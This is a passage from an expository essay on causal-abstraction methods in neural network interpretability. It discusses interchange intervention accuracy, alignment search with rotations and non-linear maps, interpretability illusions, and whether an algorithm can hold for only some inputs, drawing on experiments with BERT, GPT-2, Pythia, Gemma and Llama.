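Senthil Kumar then trained GPT-2 further so that fewer connections would carry the behaviour, and the intermediate score rose to 0.930. One plausible explanation is that the original model has other routes that partly make up for an exchange, and the further training removed them. The higher score was measured on the altered network, so it isn't evidence that the original GPT-2 follows the intermediate step 93% of the time.

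### How many exchanges are enough?

These GPT-2 scores come from three runs with 200 pairs of prompts each, and most published scores are likewise estimates from a sample. Asiaee treats them as one would treat a poll. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim is about, and the true score is the average over all of them. If the researcher fixes the number of tests, *n*, in advance, the estimate lies within

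√(ln(2/δ) / (2*n*))

of the true score with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For 200 tests and 95% confidence, this margin is about 0.10, so a score of 0.645 from one run is compatible with anything from about 0.55 to 0.74. The formula is cautious, and the three runs agreed closely, but small differences between scores of this kind deserve little weight.

The margin is also valid only if nobody looks at the results early. A researcher who checks the score after every hundred exchanges and stops when it looks good will tend to overstate it. Asiaee uses intervals that stay valid however often one checks, but they are wider. After 5,000 tests, the simplest of them has a margin of 0.046 instead of 0.019. A more refined version narrows faster when the results vary little. For the simplified digit network that scored 0.990, the refined version needed 64 tests to establish a score of at least 0.90,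 while the simple version needed 1,141.

Researchers can also look for failures without biasing the estimate. If they run a suspicious kind of exchange ten times as often as the stated distribution requires, they count each result one tenth as much. If they try many places in a network and report the best one, they need another correction, because the highest of many scores is partly luck. With 36 places, as in the first BERT study, the simplest correction widens the margin of error for 200 tests from about 0.10 to 0.13.

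All this concerns the accuracy of the estimate. Asiaee states that it doesn't settle whether the chosen score measures the right thing or whether the proposed explanation captures the network's causal structure. A narrow interval around 0.99 can occur even if the place holds a different variable that happens to give the same results on the stated pairs, or if the alignment is so flexible that almost any algorithm would have scored well.

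## How freely may an algorithm be matched to a network?

In the experiments so far, an alignment paired each variable with a group of neurons or with a whole vector. A variable could also correspond to a weighted sum of neurons, or to a complicated function of an entire layer. Researchers can find better matches when they allow more of these options, so a network that matches an algorithm only partially under strict limits may match it perfectly under looser ones.

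### Walls that run programs

Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) raised this problem long before anyone ran interchange interventions. They attacked the view that a physical system runs a program whenever we can pair its successive states with the program's. This view is too permissive, because it implies that even a wall can add 1, 2 and 3. The wall's molecules are always moving, so it passes through a series of different states. The addition algorithm also passes through a series of states: it reads the digits, holds S = 3 and *w* = 3, and outputs 6. We can pair the wall's state at noon with the first of these, its state a second later with the next, and so on. We could pair the wall's states with those of any other program in the same way.

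In 1996 David Chalmers replied that a program's states have parts, and that a system running the program must have corresponding parts. As Geiger and colleagues explain, he also required the causal relations among these parts to match those in the program, including in situations that never arise. The pairing for the wall covers only a single run. It doesn't identify a part of the wall that holds S, or specify what the wall would have done if that part had been in the state that represents 9.

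Interchange interventions test this kind of relation, but whether that protects them from Putnam's and Searle's objection depends on what we accept as a part of the network.

### Rotating the vector before the exchange

A single neuron can contribute to several variables at once. No group of neurons then holds just one variable, so exchanging neurons will fail even if the network follows the algorithm. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* illustrates this with a tiny network that checks whether two inputs are both true (1 for true, 0 for false). The algorithm stores each input in its own variable and then combines them. The network treats the inputs as a point in the plane, rotates it by 20 degrees, and stores the new coordinates in two neurons. It then adds the two neurons, subtracts 1.8, and answers "true" if the result is positive.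 This gives the right answer for all four input pairs.

The neurons hold −0.34 and 0.94 on the base input (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 on the source input (1, 1). If the algorithm takes its first variable from the source, both variables are true and so is the output. But copying the first neuron's value from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false".

Rotating both points back by 20 degrees before the exchange returns their coordinates to (0, 1) and (1, 1). Replacing the first coordinate of the base then gives (1, 1). Rotating this forward by 20 degrees gives (0.60, 1.28), and the output is 0.08, or "true". Every exchange succeeds in these coordinates, although the network is the same as before.

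In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation, and a layer may have hundreds of dimensions, so distributed alignment search finds a rotation by training. The experimenter chooses a layer and decides how many rotated coordinates to give each variable. For each pair of base and source, the program rotates both vectors, copies the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, rotates the result back, and runs the rest of the network. The program then compares the output with the one the algorithm predicts and adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the error. The network's weights stay fixed.

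The algorithm supplies the target answers, and the search looks for whatever rotation best reproduces them. To test how far this could go, the researchers ran the search on untrained networks with random weights. IIA did not improve in small networks, but it rose once the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. The researchers took this as reassurance that the method can't create a new behaviour from random structure, but the rise in large layers shows that enough random structure gives the search something to exploit.

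### A perfect score on MoNLI

The researchers applied this method to a BERT model trained to answer MoNLI perfectly. They used only the vector for the marker at the start of the input, and a version of INFER with one variable for *lexrel* and another for the presence of *not*. At layer 9, with 256 of the 768 rotated coordinates assigned to each variable, IIA was 1.00. The best alignment with unrotated neurons scored 0.51, about the score expected from a place with no effect. These scores may be somewhat too high, because they are the best of three runs and come from the examples used to train the rotation.

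The 2020 experiment found a consistent subset of only 98 examples. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the later study used a differently trained BERT and examined a different location in the network. But within the later network, changing only the alignment raised the score from about 0.5 to 1. A low score can therefore reflect the kind of alignment the researchers tried, and the earlier finding that BERT "partially" implemented the algorithm may have been due as much to the limits of their search as to BERT itself.

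The researchers then examined what the coordinates for *lexrel* contained. Keeping the first rotation fixed, they trained a second one inside those coordinates and found a part that acted as the identity of the premise noun, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. The coordinates apparently hold the two nouns separately. Exchanging both nouns also exchanges the relation between them, so the tests for *lexrel* succeed even if BERT compares the nouns only later, or never compares them in a separate step.

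A network trained on the task with two pairs of objects gave a different result. The algorithm that checks each pair reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer with a rotation, compared with 0.73 for the best alignment with unrotated neurons. The researchers then searched the coordinates matched to "the first pair matches" for the identity of the first object, and the IIA was only 0.50 to 0.51, which is chance. This network seems to store the result of the comparison without the objects themselves.

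BERT's match with INFER is much more complete than it looked in 2020, but also less informative. By the definition of causal abstraction, a state that holds two nouns can count as a value of *lexrel* as long as later layers treat all pairs with the same relation alike. An algorithm whose only variable is the premise noun also scored between 0.93 and 0.96 at layer 9. When a rotation is allowed, nearly perfect scores no longer distinguish sharply between an algorithm that compares two words and one that only stores a single word.

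### Which re-descriptions to permit

Geiger and colleagues build this freedom into their 2025 definition of implementation. We may first re-describe the system with new variables, as long as we can reverse the translation. We then look for the algorithm in the re-described system by the usual operations of ignoring, grouping and merging. The system implements the algorithm if this works for some translation in a permitted class. The class might contain only rotations, all reversible linear maps (which can also stretch and skew), or every reversible function.

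The verdict can depend on the class alone. In the small network described earlier, the middle layer holds *x* + *y*, *x* + *y* + *z*, and *z*, and the output copies the second cell. The first cell contains S but has no effect on the output, so exchanging it gives an IIA of only 0.067.

But we can re-describe the layer by keeping the first and third cells and replacing the second with the second minus the first. For the base (1, 2, 3), the new coordinates are 3, 3 and 3. Taking the first coordinate from the source (4, 5, 6) changes them to 9, 3 and 3. We add the first two coordinates to recover the second cell, which is now 12, and the network outputs 12. The output matches the algorithm's for every base and source, so IIA is 1. This map is linear and reversible, but it isn't a rotation, and no rotation of the three cells gives a perfect score. Whether we conclude that the network ignores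 S or implements the algorithm perfectly therefore depends on which class of maps we permit.

Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a circuit for the task with two pairs records whether the first pair matches but computes the final answer directly from all four objects, without using the record. Comparing the record with the answer reveals whether the second pair matches, so a re-description can recover both steps of the usual algorithm. Intervening on these steps is awkward, however. Making "the first pair matches" false requires fixing the unused record at "false" and replacing the rule for the final answer with one that looks only at the second pair and returns the opposite of whether it matches. An intervention like this adds part of the algorithm to the circuit instead of revealing a part that was already there.

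### Any network, any algorithm

If we permit every reversible function, the old objection returns in a stronger form. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any network that solves a task then matches any algorithm for that task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different states in every layer.
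- In every layer, there is some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each variable its own neuron in the right order, with at least one spare neuron in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer for every input.

The three-digit task illustrates the proof. The map translates a layer's state into new coordinates, one of which is for S. Let the map assign numbers so that no two ordinary states share a number in any coordinate. Any one coordinate then identifies the input. The coordinate for S therefore determines S, because the input determines S.

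Suppose we now take this coordinate from (4, 5, 6) and the others from (1, 2, 3). No ordinary input produces such a mixture, so the map can translate it back into any unused state of the network. The algorithm predicts 12, so we choose a state from which the network outputs 12. We do the same for every other mixture, and all the exchanges succeed. The network only has to produce correct outputs for ordinary inputs and have a state available for each output, because the map does the rest of the arithmetic.

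The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity, up to small reversible neural networks. Their first task was the one with two pairs. With rotations, IIA fell substantially by the third layer, which would suggest that the comparisons are easiest to find in the early layers. But with the complex maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. Even in networks with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80%. However, training didn't find a match for an algorithm that simply stores the first object. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map, perhaps because even the complex maps were too small.

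The language task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm's one intermediate variable records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, which determines the answer. The models came from Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from many stages of training. Complex maps reached 100% IIA in untrained models of every size, even though these models had learned no algorithm for the task. Untrained models can't do the task, so they don't satisfy the theorem's last assumption.

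The largest model Sutter and colleagues tested, with 410 million parameters, began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers scored nearly perfectly throughout training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. This suggests that training made the information easier to extract, and that the simplest map that succeeds is more informative than the highest score. But Sutter and colleagues could not justify this intuition formally. Without the restriction to linear maps, they see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity, a problem they call the non-linear representation dilemma.

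### Limiting the maps

The obvious remedy is to permit only linear maps. They are convenient, and later parts of a network can easily read linearly encoded information. But some networks use other encodings. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols, where the direction of a vector stores the symbol and its size stores the position. A researcher who allows only linear maps could miss an algorithm in such a network and report a partial match or none. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case for a causal variable in a large pretrained language model, but permitting only linear maps still means assuming how the network encodes information, which is part of what the experiment is supposed to find out.

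Another option is to penalize complex maps. The map in the proof needs a stored answer for almost every one of a million exchanges, while the algorithm needs only two additions, so any reasonable penalty would rule out the map. Intermediate cases are harder, such as comparing a two-layer map with 98% IIA to a linear one with 85%. Researchers had the same argument about probes, since a powerful probe can learn a task instead of reading the answer from the network. They proposed several ways to measure or control a probe's complexity but, as Sutter and colleagues note, never settled on one.

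We can also require the match to predict what happens with new inputs. In the Pythia experiments, the complex maps worked on new test prompts that used the same names as the training prompts, but IIA was low when the test prompts used a separate set of names. The maps had apparently learned how to handle particular names. If the variable recorded the order of the names, the match should hold whichever names were used.

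Geiger and colleagues favour this last approach, but as a requirement for good explanations. They accept that a network implements an algorithm under any reversible translation, because we can use the translation to control the network in the algorithm's terms. They add that the translation will explain little unless it also helps us predict behaviour in new situations. This position is consistent, but it makes claims like the one about BERT less informative. If every sufficiently large network with the right answers implements every algorithm for the task, we learn almost nothing from "at least partially embeds" until someone states which translations were allowed.

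### Effects from unrelated directions

Rotations and other linear maps can mislead too. Makelov and colleagues (2024) described an "interpretability illusion" that needs only two directions in a layer. One separates the inputs but has no effect on the output. The other would affect the output if it changed, but it is dormant, meaning it has the same value for all ordinary inputs. Suppose the base is at (−1, 0) in these directions and the source is at (1, 0). Exchanging either value alone leaves the output unchanged. But if we rotate by 45 degrees and exchange the coordinate along the direction halfway between the two, the base moves to (0, 1). This activates the dormant direction, so the output can change as if the network had been using the difference between the inputs.

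Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that such an exchange isn't necessarily unfaithful. A network's real representation of a variable may lie at an angle to the directions that later layers read, so that part of it has no effect. Exchanging the whole representation then includes the ineffective part. This is a good reason not to reject every exchange that involves an unused direction, but it doesn't justify the exchange in the example above, where the part that later layers read doesn't vary between inputs.

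Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, treat these illusions as a special case of a wider problem. A parasite feature joins a direction that separates the inputs to a causally unrelated direction that steers the output, and neither direction has to be dormant. They prove that a reversible linear map can join two such directions whenever the inputs form sufficiently tight and well-separated groups along the first and movement along the second reliably switches the output. Under stricter conditions, a rotation is enough. The re-description of the three-cell network worked the same way, by joining an unused cell that held S to the cell that determined the output.

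To show that this happens in practice, Sutter and colleagues used a Pythia model with a billion parameters to test a rule that no competent English speaker follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. They rotated the vector, applied a reversible linear map to only two of the rotated coordinates, and exchanged one of these. Exchanging the subject's gender in this way strongly shifted the model towards singular or plural verbs. Rotations alone had a weaker and less consistent effect.

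Nobody would have proposed that rule as an explanation of the model, so the match is harmless. A match to the carry step in two-digit addition is more worrying, because a model might really use that step. The language model Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, replacing the base's "carry" with the source's "no carry" should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had not found a variable that did this, but a search using the slightly freer map did.

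The researchers then moved prompts to many points in the plane of the two coordinates and recorded how the answers changed. The direction separating sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer by ten. For the real dependence of a verb's number on its subject's number, the corresponding directions were not perpendicular, and the prompts already lay in the regions that produced their own answers. The same kind of map could also use the carry to change sums by amounts other than ten, which a carry should never do.

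Removing both coordinates from the model lowered its accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs left it at about 99.1%. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing component, so this doesn't prove that the coordinates play no part in how the model adds. It also doesn't show that Llama has no carry variable, since one could be stored non-linearly. But together with the geometry, the small drop in accuracy is good evidence that this match was spurious.

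### Several algorithms at once

Even the strictest kind of alignment may not single out one algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to decide whether exactly one of two inputs is true. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons, which is small enough to try every group of neurons, without any rotations. They tested two algorithms. One checks whether at least one input is true and whether the inputs are not both true, then requires both conditions. The other checks whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is true, then accepts either.

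Both algorithms had alignments with an IIA of 1, and the search found 159 perfect alignments in total. The task has only four combinations of true and false, so a wrong alignment has few chances to fail. Larger tasks should rule out more. Still, limiting the maps to groups of neurons was not enough to make the explanation unique.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that we could accept several explanations if each helps us predict or control the network, or add further criteria if we want only one. For partial matches, the result means that the scores of different algorithms need not add up to 1, so if one algorithm scores 0.9, a rival may score even higher. A partial match is therefore hard to interpret until researchers have tested other plausible algorithms with the same class of maps.

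### Implementation without matching parts

All these accounts involve looking for parts of the network that correspond to steps of the algorithm. Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, doubts that most networks have such parts and proposes defining implementation by how quickly a network learns other tasks.

The functions 2*x* + 2 and 2(*x* + 1) always give the same result, but one doubles first and the other adds first. An interchange intervention can't distinguish them. Each has one input and one intermediate variable, so replacing that variable with its value from a source input produces the answer for that source input.

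Morrison instead asks what the network would have to change to learn something new. A network that computes 2*x* + 2 by multiplying and then adding needs to change only the multiplier to compute 4*x* + 2, but must also change the added number to compute 4*x* + 4. If it adds first, computing 2(*x* + 1), then 4*x* + 4 takes one change, to 4(*x* + 1), while 4*x* + 2 takes two, to 4(*x* + ½). A network that had memorised a separate answer for each input would have no advantage in learning either function.

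Morrison trained two small networks on 2*x* + 2 from different random starting weights, then trained each further on six new functions. One was faster at learning 4*x* + 4, 8*x* + 8 and 12*x* + 12, and the other was faster at 4*x* + 2, 8*x* + 2 and 12*x* + 2. On his definition, the first network doesn't implement 2*x* + 2 but might implement 2(*x* + 1), while the second doesn't implement 2(*x* + 1) but might implement 2*x* + 2.

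The definition makes implementation depend on the learning rule and the training data, as Morrison acknowledges. Two networks with identical weights could therefore count as implementing different algorithms because their learning rules differ. A network can also learn quickly for simpler reasons. If its last layer is linear, doubling that layer's weights and bias turns 2*x* + 2 into 4*x* + 4, however the earlier layers arrived at the answer. Even a network that had memorised its four answers could do this, so quick learning of 4*x* + 4 is weak evidence that a network adds before it doubles.

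## Can an algorithm hold for some inputs and not for others?

An IIA of 0.78 can come from a network that follows the algorithm on three quarters of its inputs, or from one whose failures are spread across all kinds of inputs. To find out which, we have to look at which pairs of inputs fail. The BERT experiments did this by searching for groups of inputs with no failures between them, but they didn't produce a rule for deciding whether a new input belongs to such a group. Li and colleagues look for such a rule and then use it to work out what the algorithm is missing.

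### Sorting inputs by their exchanges

Li and colleagues choose an alignment by any of the usual methods. As in the BERT study, they then build a graph with a line between any two inputs that pass the exchange in both directions. They call this an interchangeability graph. Its density is the share of possible lines that are present, so a clique has a density of 1.

Li and colleagues accept any group with a density of at least 0.98, rather than requiring a clique. Their program builds ten groups, one from each of the ten inputs with the most lines. It grows each group by repeatedly adding the input that leaves the group densest, and stops when any addition would take the density below 0.98. It keeps the largest group, removes its members from the graph, and can then search for another. The inputs left at the end form a remainder group.

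In a large group, this tolerance can admit an input that fails with every other member. A hundred inputs form 4,950 pairs, of which 99 may fail, and each input appears in 99 pairs. So the group as a whole must be close to consistent, but membership is only weak evidence that a particular input is consistent with the rest.

The last step is to train a classifier to predict the group of an input that was not in the graph. The classifier can use properties a person would name, or internal features of the network found by a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to represent an internal state as a combination of a few features from a large set. If the classifier succeeds, the groups differ in some regular way, and the properties it relies on may show what that difference is.

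### A missing variable in a logic task

Li and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-2 that they had trained on a small logic task. The network reads six tokens, and the right answer is "(*o1* and *o2*) or *o3*", where *o1* means that the third and fifth tokens differ, *o2* that the first and sixth differ, and *o3* that the second and fourth are the same. The network answered correctly 99.7% of the time.

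They started with an algorithm that had no intermediate steps, only a final answer, and searched the network for places that carry that answer. The match was nearly perfect at the output position, and they also found an earlier place with an IIA of about 0.78.

Our own calculation illustrates how such a score could arise. Suppose the earlier place carries only *o3*, and let *o4* stand for "*o1* and *o2*". After an exchange, the network outputs "*o4* of the base or *o3* of the source", while the algorithm predicts the source's own answer, "*o4* of the source or *o3* of the source". If the base and the source agree on *o4*, these outputs match and every exchange succeeds. If they disagree on *o4*, the exchange succeeds only when *o3* is true in the source.

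If the three conditions are independent and each is true half the time, *o4* is true a quarter of the time. Two random inputs then agree on it with probability (1/4)² + (3/4)² = 0.625, and the IIA is

0.625 + 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.8125.

This is close to the observed 0.78, and well above the 0.53 or so that a place with no influence would score.

The graph supported the same explanation. *o4* was false for most inputs in the dense group and true for most of the others. One classifier used the truth values of the three conditions, and another used internal features. Both could sort new inputs, and they mostly agreed.

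When *o4* is false, the final answer is *o3*, so a place that holds *o3* looks like a place that holds the answer. When *o4* is true, the answer is always "true" and no exchange should change it, so success within that group is uninformative. Exchanges succeed within the first group but often fail between the two groups. This suggests that the place holds *o3* for all inputs, rather than holding the final answer only for the three quarters of inputs where the two are equal.

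Li and colleagues then added *o4* to the algorithm and searched again. One place matched it almost perfectly, and an earlier one matched it partially. Sorting the inputs at the earlier place produced two groups. In one group *o1* was always false, so they split *o4* into *o1* and *o2*. They had now recovered every step of the formula, starting from only the output.

They also concluded that the network doesn't use "(*o1* or *o3*) and (*o2* or *o3*)", which gives the same answer on every input. An exchange can distinguish the two formulas. Suppose all three conditions are false in the base and only *o3* is true in the source. In the first formula, *o4* is false in both the base and the source, so exchanging it leaves the answer false. In the second, both bracketed expressions are true in the source, so exchanging them makes the answer true.

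The nearly perfect match for *o4* is good evidence for the first formula. However, Li and colleagues report searches only for that formula's variables. Méloux and colleagues found perfect alignments for rival algorithms on an even smaller logic task, so a search for "*o1* or *o3*" would have been a useful check.

### Finding a name in a list

A second experiment used Gemma 2, a Google language model with about two billion parameters. Each prompt had ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question about who filled one of the containers. The proposed algorithm finds the position of the relevant sentence and then retrieves the person at that position. If the question in the source prompt is about the second sentence, an exchange should make the network output the name of the second person in the base prompt.

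The graph of 512 prompts had a density of only 24%. But the program found a dense group, made up mostly of prompts that asked about the first three sentences or the last one. Li and colleagues turned this into a rule and applied it to new prompts. Among the prompts it selected, 90% of exchanges succeeded, and 81% of pairs succeeded in both directions. A classifier that used internal features did better, with 98% and 97%. (These figures describe exchanges within the selected group, not how often each classifier sorted a prompt correctly.)

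A sparse graph can easily contain such a group. If all ten positions are equally common, four of them account for 40% of the prompts but only 16% of the pairs. The match is also substantial, because two prompts in the group ask about different positions three quarters of the time, and in those cases the exchange should change the answer.

The task came from *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025), which had already reported that retrieval by position fails in the middle of a list. Earlier studies had found strong evidence for retrieval by position, but they used lists of two or three items, which have little or no middle. With twenty items, position controlled Gemma's answers at the two ends but accounted for only about 20% of its behaviour in between.

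To find out what other mechanisms the network used, they designed exchanges in which different mechanisms would produce different answers. In one example, the base says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. In the source, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The experimenter copies the source's state at the last token into the base. If the state carries the position "second", the network should answer "jam". If it carries the name Ann, the answer should be "ale", which is what Ann loves in the base. If it carries a pointer to the word *pie*, the answer should be "pie".

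The last result could also mean that the state already contains the finished answer. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used source inputs whose answer, such as *cod*, appears nowhere in the base input. Exchanging states just before retrieval did not make the network answer "cod", but exchanging them one layer later did. The earlier state therefore seems to hold a pointer to the answer, which the network cannot follow when the answer is missing from the base input.

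For items in the middle of the list, Gemma relied mainly on the name when the answer came last in its clause, and on the pointer when the answer came first. The network processes text from left to right, so the state at an early word can't contain information about a later one. The same general pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

All three mechanisms can affect the same answer, and in the middle of the list the signal for position spreads over neighbouring items. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built a model that adds the three contributions, with weights that depend on where the items are. They fitted it to 70% of their data and tested it on data they had held back. On a scale where 1 means identical probabilities, its predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to Gemma's. A model using position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.5 for treating every item as equally likely.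 Position still contributes, since removing it from the full model cut the score to about 0.67.

The boundary Li and colleagues found is therefore real but not sharp, and it also depends on the length of the text. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put about 10,000 tokens of filler between the items, the signal for position almost vanished in the first half of the list, except at the first item. The pattern "the first three and the last" describes short lists of ten sentences, and we shouldn't expect it to hold for lists in general.

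### A match that holds only within one language

In the third experiment, Li and colleagues looked for a "language" variable in Llama 3.1 8B, with prompts about the languages people speak in various cities. They used a version of distributed alignment search designed to change the language without changing other facts about the city, such as its continent. The IIA on test cities was only 14.3%, but the graph contained a dense group of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking cities. Within each group, about 98% of exchanges succeeded. A classifier with access to internal features sorted new cities with 90% accuracy.

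The 98% is much weaker evidence than the similar figure for lists. If two cities are both English-speaking, swapping their languages should leave the answer as "English", so a location in the network with no influence on the answer would pass this test every time. The BERT study required each subset to contain both values of *lexrel*, and a similar rule here would have excluded a group with only one language.

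Li and colleagues conclude that the coordinates separate a few major languages but don't represent language in general. The exchanges don't establish even this, because they would also succeed within a language and fail between languages if the coordinates had no effect on the answer. The classifier shows that the network's state contains information about the language, but like a probe, it doesn't show that the network uses this information at the chosen coordinates.

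### Combining several algorithms

If an algorithm holds for only some inputs, another may hold for the rest, and other experiments make this plausible. *Circuits* are sets of components and connections that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for different versions of the same task, such as sentences with two people and sentences with three. A circuit found on one version often failed on another, except in arithmetic. However, different circuits may implement the same algorithm. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports evidence that a single mechanism underlies a copying task, even though the circuits varied with the input.

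*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) proposes an exact way to state the hypothesis that a network implements different algorithms for different inputs. It divides the inputs into groups and assigns an algorithm to each group. For a given input, only the variables of the assigned algorithm are active, and the others have an empty value. In one example, the combined algorithm adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. It computes *x* + *y* first if *x* is at most 3, computes *y* + *z* first if *x* is 4, 5 or 6, and adds all three at once if *x* is larger.

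They call the last of these the trivial model. Its only intermediate variable is the final answer, so it doesn't describe how the network computed it. It is also always available. The trivial model had perfect IIA at every layer of a GPT-2 trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10.

Assigning every input to the trivial model therefore gives perfect results but no insight. Pîslar and colleagues measure this trade-off with two quantities. Faithfulness is the IIA within the groups, and strength is the share of inputs assigned to something other than the trivial model. The researcher chooses a minimum faithfulness. A program then finds the largest set of inputs on which a single algorithm reaches that minimum, assigns those inputs to that algorithm, and repeats the search on the rest. Inputs on which no algorithm reaches the minimum go to the trivial model.

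In the early layers of the addition network, the three numbers were still separate, and by layer 11 only their sum could be found. In the layers between, no non-trivial algorithm fully matched the network, though "*x* + *y* first" did better than the other two orders. At layer 7, combining algorithms explained more inputs than using a single one when the required faithfulness was between 0.9 and 1, but made no difference at 0.8.

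Pîslar and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to evaluate logical expressions of the form

OP₁(OP₂(X) B OP₃(Y)).

X and Y are true or false, B is "and" or "or", and each OP either negates what follows or leaves it unchanged, which gives 64 possible inputs. At layer 10, when perfect faithfulness was required, the single algorithms each covered at most half of the inputs. One combination of algorithms covered 75%, and another, which tracked OP₂ on some inputs and OP₁(OP₂(X)) on others, covered 88%.

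Some improvement is almost guaranteed, because the program starts with the largest set of inputs that one algorithm explains and then adds to it. The improvement could be large even if the exchanges are made at places in the network that have no influence on the answer. An algorithm whose variable is OP₂(X) predicts no change when both inputs have the same value of OP₂(X), so the 32 inputs for which OP₂(X) is true pass every exchange with one another. Of the other 32, the 16 in which OP₂ leaves X unchanged pass every exchange for a second algorithm whose variable is OP₂. That makes 48 of the 64 inputs, or 75%.

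So a combination that covers 75% isn't yet evidence that the network uses either algorithm. The 88%, about 56 inputs, is more than two such places could achieve. But the program chose the groups and measured its success on the same 64 inputs, so we still can't tell whether the division follows a rule.

### Can a well-chosen subset rescue any hypothesis?

Choosing the inputs after seeing the results can make a poor algorithm look good. Removing the inputs that cause failures raises the score, whatever the reason for the failures. Dividing the inputs into groups has a similar effect, because exchanges between groups are no longer tested. With 1,000 inputs in two equal groups, half of the million exchanges remain. With 1,000 groups of one, each input is exchanged only with itself, which succeeds whenever the network's answer is right. The combined algorithm could then have a strength of 100%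 even though it is a lookup table with 1,000 entries.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) puts part of this objection in general terms. If some explanation passes every test exactly, removing tests can only add to the explanations that do so. In the logic task, for example, "this place holds *o3*" and "this place holds the final answer" fit equally well once we keep only the inputs with *o4* false. The paper also recommends running the whole analysis on networks with random weights, which would show how large the groups become when there is nothing to find.

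A lookup table with an entry for every input is accurate, but it saves no work, as an account of a mechanism should. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to find the largest of four numbers and looked for proofs of how often the networks were right. Running all of the roughly 17 million inputs established an average accuracy of 99.92% and took about 2⁴⁷ operations. A proof that used some knowledge of how the networks work guaranteed an accuracy of only 95.3%, but it took about four million times fewer operations.

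One way to defend the claim that an algorithm holds for a subset of inputs is to show that the subset predicts something new. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give more weight to an explanation's success on data that were unavailable when it was made than to its fit with the data it was made for. The rule for lists passes this test on new prompts of the same kind, and the weighted model of Gur-Arieh and colleagues passes it on held-out data. The combinations of Pîslar and colleagues have not yet been tested this way. A bare list of inputs can't pass because it doesn't classify new inputs.

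But predicting which inputs belong to a group doesn't show that the algorithm holds for them. The language classifier did well on new cities even though the exchanges within each language were uninformative. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, proposes a harder test, which is to change the inputs so that the supposed mechanism should still work but competing shortcuts should not. For the language variable, a first step would be to try exchanges between two languages within the supposed region.

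Another defence is that the region has a short description. Ten yes-or-no choices are enough to specify which positions in a list belong to it, however many prompts there are, whereas an arbitrary subset of 512 prompts can require 512 choices, one for each prompt. But the length of a description depends on the vocabulary. "English-speaking cities" is a short description only for someone who already has the concept, and anyone else would need a long list. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) accepts that complexity depends partly on the interpreter's frame of reference. For lists, the rule that is easier to state is also less accurate. It is correct for 81% of pairs, compared with 97% for the rule based on internal features.

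A researcher can also charge for each added region. The principle of minimum description length, which *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) applies to training, chooses the hypothesis *H* that minimises

|*H*| + |*D* : *H*|.

The first term is the length of the hypothesis, and the second is the length of the data *D* given the hypothesis. Adding a region increases the first term, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces the second by more.

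This rules out the lookup table as long as *D* includes the exchanges between groups, because the table predicts none of them and we would have to record each result separately. The penalty is weaker against an ordinary hand-picked subset. A graph of 512 prompts has about 131,000 pairs, so the one bit per prompt needed to specify the subset is a small penalty for predicting many of those pairs better. The penalty therefore needs to be combined with a test on new inputs. The penalty also does not always identify a single explanation, and Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not do so in their experiments.

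A restriction is convincing when there is a reason to expect it apart from the failures themselves. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt a similar test from the philosopher Samuel Schindler, under which an added assumption is ad hoc if it explains awkward data but gets no support from the original theory or from background knowledge. Restricting retrieval by position to the ends of a list has some support, because language models were already known to use information in the middle of long texts less well. The restriction in the logic task has even better support. If a place holds *o3*, we can work out from the formula which exchanges will fail when we mistake *o3* for the final answer. Once we correct the mistake, we no longer need the restriction, because one algorithm accounts for both the successes and the failures.

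## If all the answers are right, has the algorithm been learned?

Philosophers of language argued about this question before networks like BERT existed. In 1970 W. V. Quine distinguished behaviour that fits a rule from behaviour guided by one. Behaviour fits any rule that describes it correctly, so if two grammars allow exactly the same sentences, a speaker who fits one also fits the other. Quine thought a rule guides someone only if they know it and can state it. By that standard BERT could never be guided by INFER, and most people couldn't be guided by the grammar of their own language. Linguists who followed Noam Chomsky wanted an intermediate category for rules that speakers can't state but that still help cause what they say.

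### A hundred sentences, twenty words

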